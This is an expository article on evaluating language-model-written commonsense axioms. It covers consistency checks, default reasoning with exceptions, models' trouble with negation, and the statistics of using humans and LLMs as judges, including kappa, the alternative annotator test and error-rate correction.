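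The team also had models work out the relationships in a family of 11 people from 10 given facts. DeepSeek-R1 called the same person a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another. The given facts determine the right answers, so the scores for this task are error rates, ranging from 2% for o4-mini to 84% for a small DeepSeek model.

All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The method also relies on dates having a single correct order, which axioms about grinning and sleeping do not have. But the idea of scoring a set by the smallest change that would make it consistent still applies to axioms.

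### Rules with exceptions

"Birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" are both acceptable things to say. But if "birds fly" means that every bird flies, those two statements and "penguins are birds" can all be true only if there are no penguins. A solver may still report that the three are consistent, because in standard logic "all penguins are birds" is true if there are none.

*Defeasibility* (2023) notes that most everyday knowledge is only approximately correct, and that new information can defeat a conclusion drawn from it. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is an emu. Logicians have tried to capture this reasoning with default rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that these rules permit a conclusion only if it is consistent with other information. If we read "birds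 fly" as a default, it doesn't apply to penguins, so it doesn't contradict the statement that penguins can't fly.

This reading does not excuse everything. Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Deciding Consistency of Databases Containing Defeasible and Strict Information*, distinguish exceptions from outright contradictions. "Typically, birds fly" and "typically, birds do not fly" cannot both describe a world that has birds in it. They interpret "typically, A's are B's" as a very high probability that an A is a B, and "all A's are B's" as a probability of exactly 1:

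- typically: P(B | A) ≥ 1 − ε
- all: P(B | A) = 1

A set of rules is consistent if, for every ε above zero, some assignment of probabilities satisfies all the rules. The assignment must also give each rule's condition a probability above zero, so rules about penguins can't be satisfied by assuming that there are no penguins.

Checking every ε would be impossible, but Goldszmidt and Pearl proved that a simple procedure gives the same result. It uses the notion of a tolerated rule. A rule is tolerated if there could be a case that fits it, with both the condition and the conclusion true, and that breaks none of the other rules. The procedure is:

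1. Find a default rule that the remaining rules tolerate, and remove it.
2. Repeat until no default rules are left.
3. Check that each strict rule is tolerated by the other strict rules.

If step 1 or step 3 fails, the set is inconsistent, and the conflict lies among the rules that are left.

The rules "typically, birds fly", "typically, penguins do not fly" and "all penguins are birds" are consistent because we can remove them one at a time, each with an example that fits it and violates none of the remaining rules. A flying robin fits the first rule. Once that rule is removed, a penguin that stays on the ground fits the second. Any penguin fits the third.

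If "typically, birds fly" is changed to "all birds fly", the only default rule left is the one about penguins. A case that fits this rule would be a penguin that doesn't fly. No such case is possible, because every penguin is a bird and every bird flies. The procedure therefore stops at step 1, and the set is inconsistent.

Default rules can also conflict as a group. Adding "typically, birds are penguins" to the consistent set makes it inconsistent. If at least 90% of birds are penguins and at least 90% of penguins don't fly, then at least 81% of birds don't fly, so it can't be true that 90% of them do.

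The result depends on "typically" meaning nearly always. If it meant only "more than half", the same rules could all be true. For instance, 60 of 100 birds could be penguins, and 36 of those penguins could be flightless while the other 64 birds fly. Then most birds would fly, most birds would be penguins, and most penguins would not fly. Anyone checking axioms for contradictions therefore has to decide how strong a generalization each one expresses.

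The axioms about sleepers also become compatible if we read the one about talking as a default, meaning that sleepers typically do not talk and the people who answer questions in their sleep are exceptions. Whether the original set contains a contradiction therefore depends on how we read that axiom.

A consistent set of defaults may still leave a question unanswered. In a well-known example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The rules don't contradict each other, but they don't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist.

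For 2,000 default rules, the procedure needs at most about two million satisfiability checks. That is close to the number of pairs of rules, but the procedure covers conflicts among any number of rules. Each check involves many rules, so it may take much longer than comparing two sentences. Someone also has to translate every axiom into logic and decide which ones allow exceptions.

Language models may not be reliable enough to make that decision. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models with yes-or-no questions about 20 patterns of default reasoning. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 96% of the questions correctly, while seven models scored near chance and three scored well below chance.

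The models were much worse at recognizing that a default allows exceptions. One question was whether it deductively follows from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" that Chuck is cute. It doesn't, because Chuck may be an exception. On such questions, the models averaged only 25%. They may have read "Cats are cute" as a claim about every cat, or failed to distinguish a strict conclusion from a reasonable one, and some may have tended to answer yes. A checker that treats generalizations as universal rules would report that "Birds can fly" contradicts "Penguins are birds that can't fly."

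The models did better when a question stated the exception outright. Given that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird that does not fly, they answered correctly 87% of the time on average, declining to infer that Tweety flies. Reasoning step by step often made the models worse. It lowered the accuracy of models that scored above 75% by 11 points on average, partly because they started treating exceptions as counterexamples to the generalization. The study included none of today's leading models.

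### Knowledge that a model uses but does not state

A model's axioms can also conflict with its other answers. In *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CoCo to test whether a model that can apply a piece of knowledge also answers correctly when asked about it directly. Its 39,000 items come from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events and their consequences.

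An application item combines two or three facts. For example, playing a football game makes a person tired, and a tired person wants to rest. The model has to say what someone will want to do after the effect of playing football, and it also answers a separate multiple-choice question about each fact. Li and colleagues calculated two scores:

- **FAIScore:** among the combined questions that the model answered correctly, the share for which it also got every underlying fact right.
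- **APPScore:** among the combined questions for which it got every fact right, the share that it answered correctly.

| | Combined questions correct | FAIScore | APPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.8% | 90.3% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 49.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.9% | 47.0% | 72.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 68.2% |

GPT-4o therefore got at least one underlying fact wrong for half of the combined questions it answered correctly. Li and colleagues see this as a failure of internal consistency, but much of it is probably just a lack of knowledge. Judging from the scores, GPT-4o got all the facts right for only about 43% of all the combined questions, compared with about 85% for people. A model that missed so many single facts could hardly have a FAIScore far above 50%.

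Some of the answers marked wrong may be acceptable. For the effect of playing football, the options included "feel tired", "feel happy" and "get hurt". A model that chose "feel happy" would lose credit without contradicting anything. One member of the team scored 87% on 100 questions from the dataset, so a perfect score may be impossible.

CoCo gives some support for having a model recall relevant knowledge before it answers. When GPT-4o did this, its FAIScore rose from 49.7% to 55.5% and its APPScore from 75.1% to 80.4%.

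Models' statements conflict more directly when the facts are negative. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 4,000 commonsense facts, half of them negative, such as that lions do not live in the ocean. For each fact, they asked a yes-or-no question, such as "Do lions live in the ocean?", and separately asked for a short, factual sentence using keywords, such as "lion, located at, ocean". Models often answered the question correctly but still wrote that lions live in the ocean.

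The table shows how often three models were right about the negative facts when the prompt contained two worked examples.

| Model | Yes-or-no question | Written sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 81.0% | 15.9% |
| InstructGPT (002) | 86.1% | 48.7% |
| ChatGPT | 82.0% | 69.8% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts that models learn from word statistics and to how seldom people write down negative facts. The task may also have contributed, because keywords like "lion" and "ocean" encourage a model to write a sentence that connects them. The gap was smallest for ChatGPT, the newest of these models, and ten worked examples reduced it further, to 7.3 points (85.7% against 78.4%). It may be even smaller in current models.

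This matters for axioms because a model has to write them, and writing was the harder task. It also suggests a quick check that requires no comparison between axioms. After a model writes an axiom, the researcher can ask it in a new conversation whether the axiom is true, much as REFLEX does with every statement in its graph. If the model answers "no", it has contradicted itself.

### Trouble with "neither"

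Contradiction checks depend on handling negation correctly, and more recent evidence suggests that models have difficulty with it. Junias and Pacheco built LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA by combining possible answers to everyday questions in pairs. One question is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. Correct answers include "local events and social venues" and "neither quiet retreats nor empty parks". Each question has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

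The scores below are macro-F1, which was close to accuracy in this test. "Fine-tuned" means the team trained the model on examples from the benchmark.

| Model | And | Or | Neither/nor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1 | 76.7 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 93.6 | 94.4 | 89.5 |

LLaMA-3.3-70B scored lower on "neither/nor" than random guessing would (about 25), so it was biased toward wrong options. Perhaps it often picked an option that named two likely places, as if the words "neither" and "nor" were missing.

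Two people who reviewed a sample of the benchmark found that its recorded answers were right for only 73.6% of the "neither/nor" questions, compared with 89.2% of the "and" questions. In a small test with ten questions of each type, people scored 70% on "neither/nor". Errors in the recorded answers could explain a score in the seventies, but not one of 13.4. The task is also learnable, since a small model did well after training, though some of its improvement could come from picking up patterns in how GPT-4o-mini wrote the options.

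Gemini 3 Flash Preview did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on "neither/nor", so newer models may have improved further. Until someone tests them, a researcher who uses a model to find contradictions should first test it on pairs of statements that differ only in a negation.

### Why a consistent set can still be false

A set of axioms can be consistent even if the axioms are false, because consistency depends only on how they relate to each other. Suppose we swap the words "day" and "night" throughout a set of true axioms. In the new set, the sun shines at night and people turn on lamps when day falls. These axioms are false, but the swap doesn't change the logical relations between them, so if the original set was consistent, the new one is too.

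The timelines that Lin and colleagues tested could also be consistent but wrong. A model that put every event in reverse order would get a perfect inconsistency score of 0%. Lin and colleagues illustrate this problem with an imaginary model that places every country at the North Pole.

Consistency is even weaker evidence of truth when the statements are unrelated. There are 1,024 ways to label ten unrelated statements true or false. All are consistent, but only one labels every statement correctly. Axioms written for thousands of unrelated photo captions are mostly unrelated too, so a false axiom about green headscarves probably won't contradict any other axiom.

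Repairing a contradiction can turn a correct label into an incorrect one. One of the questions that REFLEX got wrong asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, both of which are false according to Kassner and colleagues. It correctly labeled as false the conclusion that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but this was inconsistent with the other two labels. The solver restored consistency at the lowest penalty by changing that correct label to "true".

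## How far human and model judges can be trusted

Nearly every score for axioms depends on people or models to label statements, and both make mistakes. Jayaweera and colleagues relied on Claude's ratings and reviewed only a small subset of them by hand. They call the ratings "generally reliable", but they don't report how many they reviewed or how often they disagreed with Claude. Readers therefore have to assess the ratings by how well model judges have matched people on similar tasks.

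### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and a model each label 100 axioms true or false, and their labels match on 90. If each of them labeled 90 axioms true, this is less impressive than it sounds. Handing out the same labels at random would produce about 82 matches, because both would say "true" on 81% of the axioms and "false" on 1%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

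Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each had labeled half the axioms true, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa can be low when nearly all the labels are the same, because the agreement expected by chance is already high. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. In the first example its estimate is 18%, which gives a score of 0.88 instead of 0.44. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

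No single kappa value is high enough for every task. People also disagree with each other, so it is more useful to compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator:

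1. Have at least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the model's label or that person's label matches more of the other people's labels. A tie counts for both.
3. Test statistically whether the model does at least as well as the person, with a small allowance in the model's favor because its labels are cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
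4. Repeat this for each person. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed their test with some prompt. They also proved that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority's label, so a judge that shared every popular misconception would do perfectly.

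### Goalies, referees and ballerinas

In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the test to plausibility. They had models write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action, such as catching a soccer ball on a soccer field. Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics each rated all 120 sentences in 30 sets on a four-point scale.

The average kappa between two people was 0.529, and between GPT-5.1 and a person it was 0.530. Most disagreements were small, so the weighted kappas were much higher, at 0.806 and 0.821. The eight raters had similar training, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

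A judge passed if its average kappa with people was, with 95% confidence, no more than 0.05 below the human average. Two of the six models passed, GPT-5.1 only with extended reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only without it. Sonnet's kappa was only 0.007 higher when it passed (0.528) than when it failed (0.521).

The results by category are less reassuring. In the table, the agreement columns show AC1 for the simpler choice between plausible and implausible, and the last column shows GPT-5.1's accuracy on all four categories.

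| Intended category | Who catches the ball | Mean human rating (1 to 4) | Agreement between people | Agreement between GPT-5.1 and people | GPT-5.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | A goalie | 1.21 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 93% |
| Somewhat plausible | A referee | 1.89 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 30% |
| Somewhat implausible | A hockey player | 2.58 | 0.426 | 0.525 | 57% |
| Clearly implausible | A ballerina | 3.86 | 0.917 | 0.958 | 93% |

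Baghel and colleagues emphasize the 57%, which was the best result of any evaluator on the somewhat implausible sentences. GPT-5.1 did even worse on the somewhat plausible ones, scoring 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But it usually missed by only one step, and people found the same sentences hard.

An axiom is meant to be self-evident, so a good one should resemble the sentence about the goalie. But researchers most need a judge for doubtful axioms, which are closer to the examples of the referee and the hockey player.

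### Why matching people can mean little

When people disagree a great deal, a model can agree with them as well as they agree with each other and still often be wrong. Suppose half of a set of axioms are true, and each person labels an axiom correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree on 90.5% of the axioms, for a kappa of 0.81. If each person is right only 70% of the time, they agree on 58%, and kappa falls to 0.16. Under the same assumptions, a model whose kappa with people equals the kappa between two people is right 95% of the time in the first case and only 70% in the second.

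Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, found the same problem in a newer version of the alternative annotator test. Their procedure replaces one of the three human labels for each item with the model's label, then measures how agreement among the three changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two annotators. The model passes if agreement falls by less than a tenth of the original human disagreement, after allowing for chance variation.

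This margin is wider when people disagree more, because it equals 0.1 × (1 − human agreement). Human agreement was 0.28 on ChaosNLI, a dataset with many labels for each inference problem, so the margin is 0.072. With agreement of 0.90, it would be 0.01. In simulations, a model that labeled items at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which ChaosNLI slightly exceeds.

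A pass means more when people are usually right. On CIFAR-10H, a set of object photographs with known correct labels, the average person was 94% accurate. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

High agreement between people and a model doesn't prove that their judgments are accurate, because both can share the same biases. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that such biases limit every test based on human labels.

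### Arguments that change people's ratings

Human labels for commonsense questions are often open to dispute. In the earlier study of 250 benchmark questions, raters did not find the recorded answer the most plausible for more than a fifth of the questions. People can also change their ratings when they read an argument.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 questions from two commonsense benchmarks, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. They had GPT-4o write one short argument for and one against the plausibility of each question's gold answer, and did the same for one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The gold answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms.

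People recruited online then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The team compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ones made without any argument, and put the same questions to 17 language models. The table shows the average changes.

| Raters and benchmark | Gold answer, argument for | Wrong answer, argument for | Gold answer, argument against | Wrong answer, argument against |
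|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Social IQA | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| People, CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | +0.45 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| OpenAI models, Social IQA | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 |
| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | +0.25 | +1.03 | −1.74 | −0.76 |
| Other models, Social IQA | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | +0.31 | +0.92 | −1.21 | −0.47 |

Arguments against an answer lowered people's ratings by an average of 0.94 points on Social IQA and 0.76 on CommonsenseQA. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, the ratings still fell by 0.35 and 0.41 points.

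People rated gold answers lower after reading an argument for those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes readers wonder why it needs defending. The drop may also have occurred because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, whose raters may have been more generous. Comparing ratings given after an argument for an answer with ratings given after an argument against it avoids that problem, because the team collected both sets under the same procedure. The averages of these two sets still differed by 1.05 points on Social IQA and 0.77 on CommonsenseQA.

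Reviewers who check a model's ratings by hand should label each axiom before they see what the judge decided. Claude's prompt in the axiom study asked for a short explanation with each rating, so a reviewer who sees "9, because injured people do not smile" before labeling has already read an argument for the 9. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations that may not exist in a catalog, reports a similar flaw. Its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls human labels toward it.

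### Do judges favor their own output?

Earlier research had found that models can recognize and favor their own text, so Palta and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models separately. GPT-4o's arguments against an answer lowered those models' ratings by about 1.2 points on average, compared with about 0.8 for other companies' models. The team suspects self-preference, but that should also have made GPT-4o's arguments in favor of an answer more persuasive to OpenAI's models, and those arguments raised ratings by roughly 0.6 points in both groups.

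STRIVE also found little sign that judges favor their own work. As a judge, GPT-5.1 gave its top grade to 28.3% of the sets of sentences it had written in one pass and to the same share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. In the axiom study, Claude rated axioms by models from Meta and OpenAI, so it was not judging its own work, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

### Errors that judges share

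If judges made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among several good ones would usually beat any single judge. Baghel and colleagues tested this on the 30 somewhat implausible sentences, using 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting. All 11 got the same five sentences wrong. A majority vote among the six best combinations was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the best single judge, because adding more judges reinforced the mistakes they shared.

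Likewise, a model that checks another model's axiom will approve a popular error if both learned it from similar text.

Judges can also disagree sharply. Baghel and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-30B each grade whole sets of four sentences. A set got the top grade only if all four sentences fit their categories, the scene made sense, and the four people would look different in photographs. GPT-5.1 gave the top grade to 28.3% of the sets it had written in one pass, while Qwen gave it to 51.7% of the same sets.

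Qwen and GPT-5.1 differed in more than leniency. After GPT-5.1 revised its sets in response to a judge's feedback, the share with top grades rose from 28.3% to 75.0% under GPT-5.1's grading but fell from 51.7% to 41.7% under Qwen's. The feedback also appears to have come from GPT-5.1, so the revisions may have suited that judge's standards without making the sets better. A researcher who used Claude's ratings to improve axioms and then reported Claude's ratings of the result would face the same problem.

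Baghel and colleagues defend the cheaper judge, Qwen, by pointing out that when it gave a revised set the top grade, GPT-5.1 agreed 81.5% of the time. They compare this with 50%, but GPT-5.1 gave the top grade to 75.7% of all the revised sets. The kappa between the two judges, calculated from the paper's counts, is only about 0.12.

### Small changes in the prompt or the scale

A judge's apparent quality can depend heavily on its prompt. One of Calderon and colleagues' datasets contains ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the average share of annotators that Gemini 1.5 Flash matched or beat from 0.02 to 0.61, but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03. A pass requires at least 0.5, so on these averages the examples made Gemini pass and GPT-4o fail.

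Newer models often fail too. Omar and colleagues tested 18 of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95. Some of the extra passes are probably luck, because trying more methods gives a model more chances to pass.

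Measured agreement between a model and people also depends on the rating scale and the statistic. GPT-5.1's plausibility ratings had a kappa with people of 0.530 on four categories and 0.686 when Baghel and colleagues merged these into plausible and implausible. On whether two people would look different in photographs, GPT-5.1's agreement with people was lower than the agreement between people by kappa (0.113 against 0.407) but slightly higher by AC1 (0.774 against 0.747). The two statistics diverge most when one answer is much more common than the other, and most of these pairs did look different.

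Nobody has published a comparable check of Claude's ratings of axioms on a ten-point scale, so it is unclear whether Claude reliably distinguishes an 8 from a 9.

### Using plausibility to understand a sentence

Rating a sentence's plausibility is different from using plausibility to interpret it. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tests the second ability with ambiguous Turkish sentences. One says that the bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong. Grammatically, either person could have run away, but fashion models are more likely than bodyguards to flee from reporters.

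The study used 40 such sentences, half of which made one reading more plausible and half the other. The 86 Turkish speakers chose the reading in which the main noun (here, the bodyguard) did the action in 65.2% of cases when plausibility favored it and 26.3% when plausibility counted against it, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. The shifts for three language models were 0, +10 and −20 points, so the third model chose that reading more often when it was less plausible.

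The comparison is weak evidence about current judges. One model was a Turkish version of GPT-2, another had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the third, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was tested on only 20 of the sentences. Karakaş left out the strongest models for Turkish, and none of the three shifts in the models' choices was statistically reliable.

The tasks also differed. People answered a question about each sentence, while Karakaş inferred the models' choices from the probabilities they gave to two possible continuations. STRIVE suggests that relying on probabilities could understate what a model knows. When Baghel and colleagues ranked 120 sentences by Qwen3-30B's word probabilities, their best method put 58 in the right category. When they asked a Qwen3-30B model to judge the sentences, it got 77 right, even without extended reasoning.

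### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An imperfect judge can still produce a usable score if researchers know how often it errs in each direction. They need two figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true axioms that the judge accepts.
- **Specificity** is the share of false axioms that the judge rejects.

The judge accepts most of the true axioms and, by mistake, some of the false ones. The observed rate of acceptance is therefore:

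observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

Suppose a judge accepts 64% of a model's axioms, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. These numbers are invented, although 64% is also the correct rate of gpt-oss-120b on SNLI. The corrected rate is:

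(0.64 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.60 ≈ 0.567

Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the correct rate (CR) from 0.64 to 0.567 and the net correct rate (NCR) from 0.28 to 0.13. Out of 1,000 axioms, about 567 would be true. The judge would accept 510 of these and 130 of the 433 false ones, for a total of 640 accepted.

The correction can also raise a score. If a strict judge with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.95 accepted the same 64%, the corrected rate would be 0.59 / 0.60, or about 98%. Without knowing the judge's error rates, readers can't tell whether a score of 64% means nearly half the axioms are false or almost none are.

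A judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct for its errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge that accepts most answers will look accurate whenever most answers are correct. If 90% of axioms are true, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The correction formula's denominator is then 0, so no correction is possible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is also unstable when the denominator is small.

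### How many human labels the correction needs

Estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires a sample of axioms that both people and the judge have labeled. Sensitivity is the share of true axioms that the judge labels true, and specificity is the share of false axioms that it labels false, with the human labels taken as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for choosing how many true and false axioms people should label.

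Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The table uses the first invented judge and 2,000 judged axioms, and assumes that half the axioms in the human sample are true. The intervals are approximate.

| Axioms labeled by people | 95% interval for CR | 95% interval for NCR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.74 | −0.21 to 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.47 to 0.66 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.04 to 0.22 |

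Without the correction, the interval for NCR would run from about 0.24 to 0.32. This interval is narrow, but it is centered on the wrong value and excludes the corrected estimate of 0.13. With 200 human labels, having the judge rate an unlimited number of axioms would reduce the margin of error for CR only from 0.092 to 0.085.

Small samples have caused problems in real studies. In the study of recommendations, one catalog had only three human-labeled items for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a sounder basis for its correction. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by scientific reviewers made similar points. On 164 human-labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968.

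For a single model, the correction may not be worth making. If people labeled 200 randomly chosen axioms, the share they marked true would, without using the judge, have a margin of error of about 0.07, smaller than the 0.092 above. With the same labels, a method called PPI++ would reduce the margin to about 0.055 in the invented example. It starts with the share that people marked true, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full set and on the labeled sample.

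The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when researchers compare many models, because they can reuse one set of human labels for all of them. That works only if the judge errs at the same rates on each model's axioms. A stronger model may write false axioms that are harder to spot, which would lower the judge's specificity on its output. The study of scientific reviews made a similar assumption. It applied the same error rates to comparisons between two human reviewers, although its labeled pairs included none, and it describes this as "plausible but untested".

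For axioms, the error rates probably depend on the gold label too, since Claude saw that label and gave low ratings to most axioms for neutral pairs. Researchers would do better to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs, though this takes about three times as many human labels for the same precision. They should also have several people label each axiom and report the kappa between them, because the formula treats the human labels as correct.
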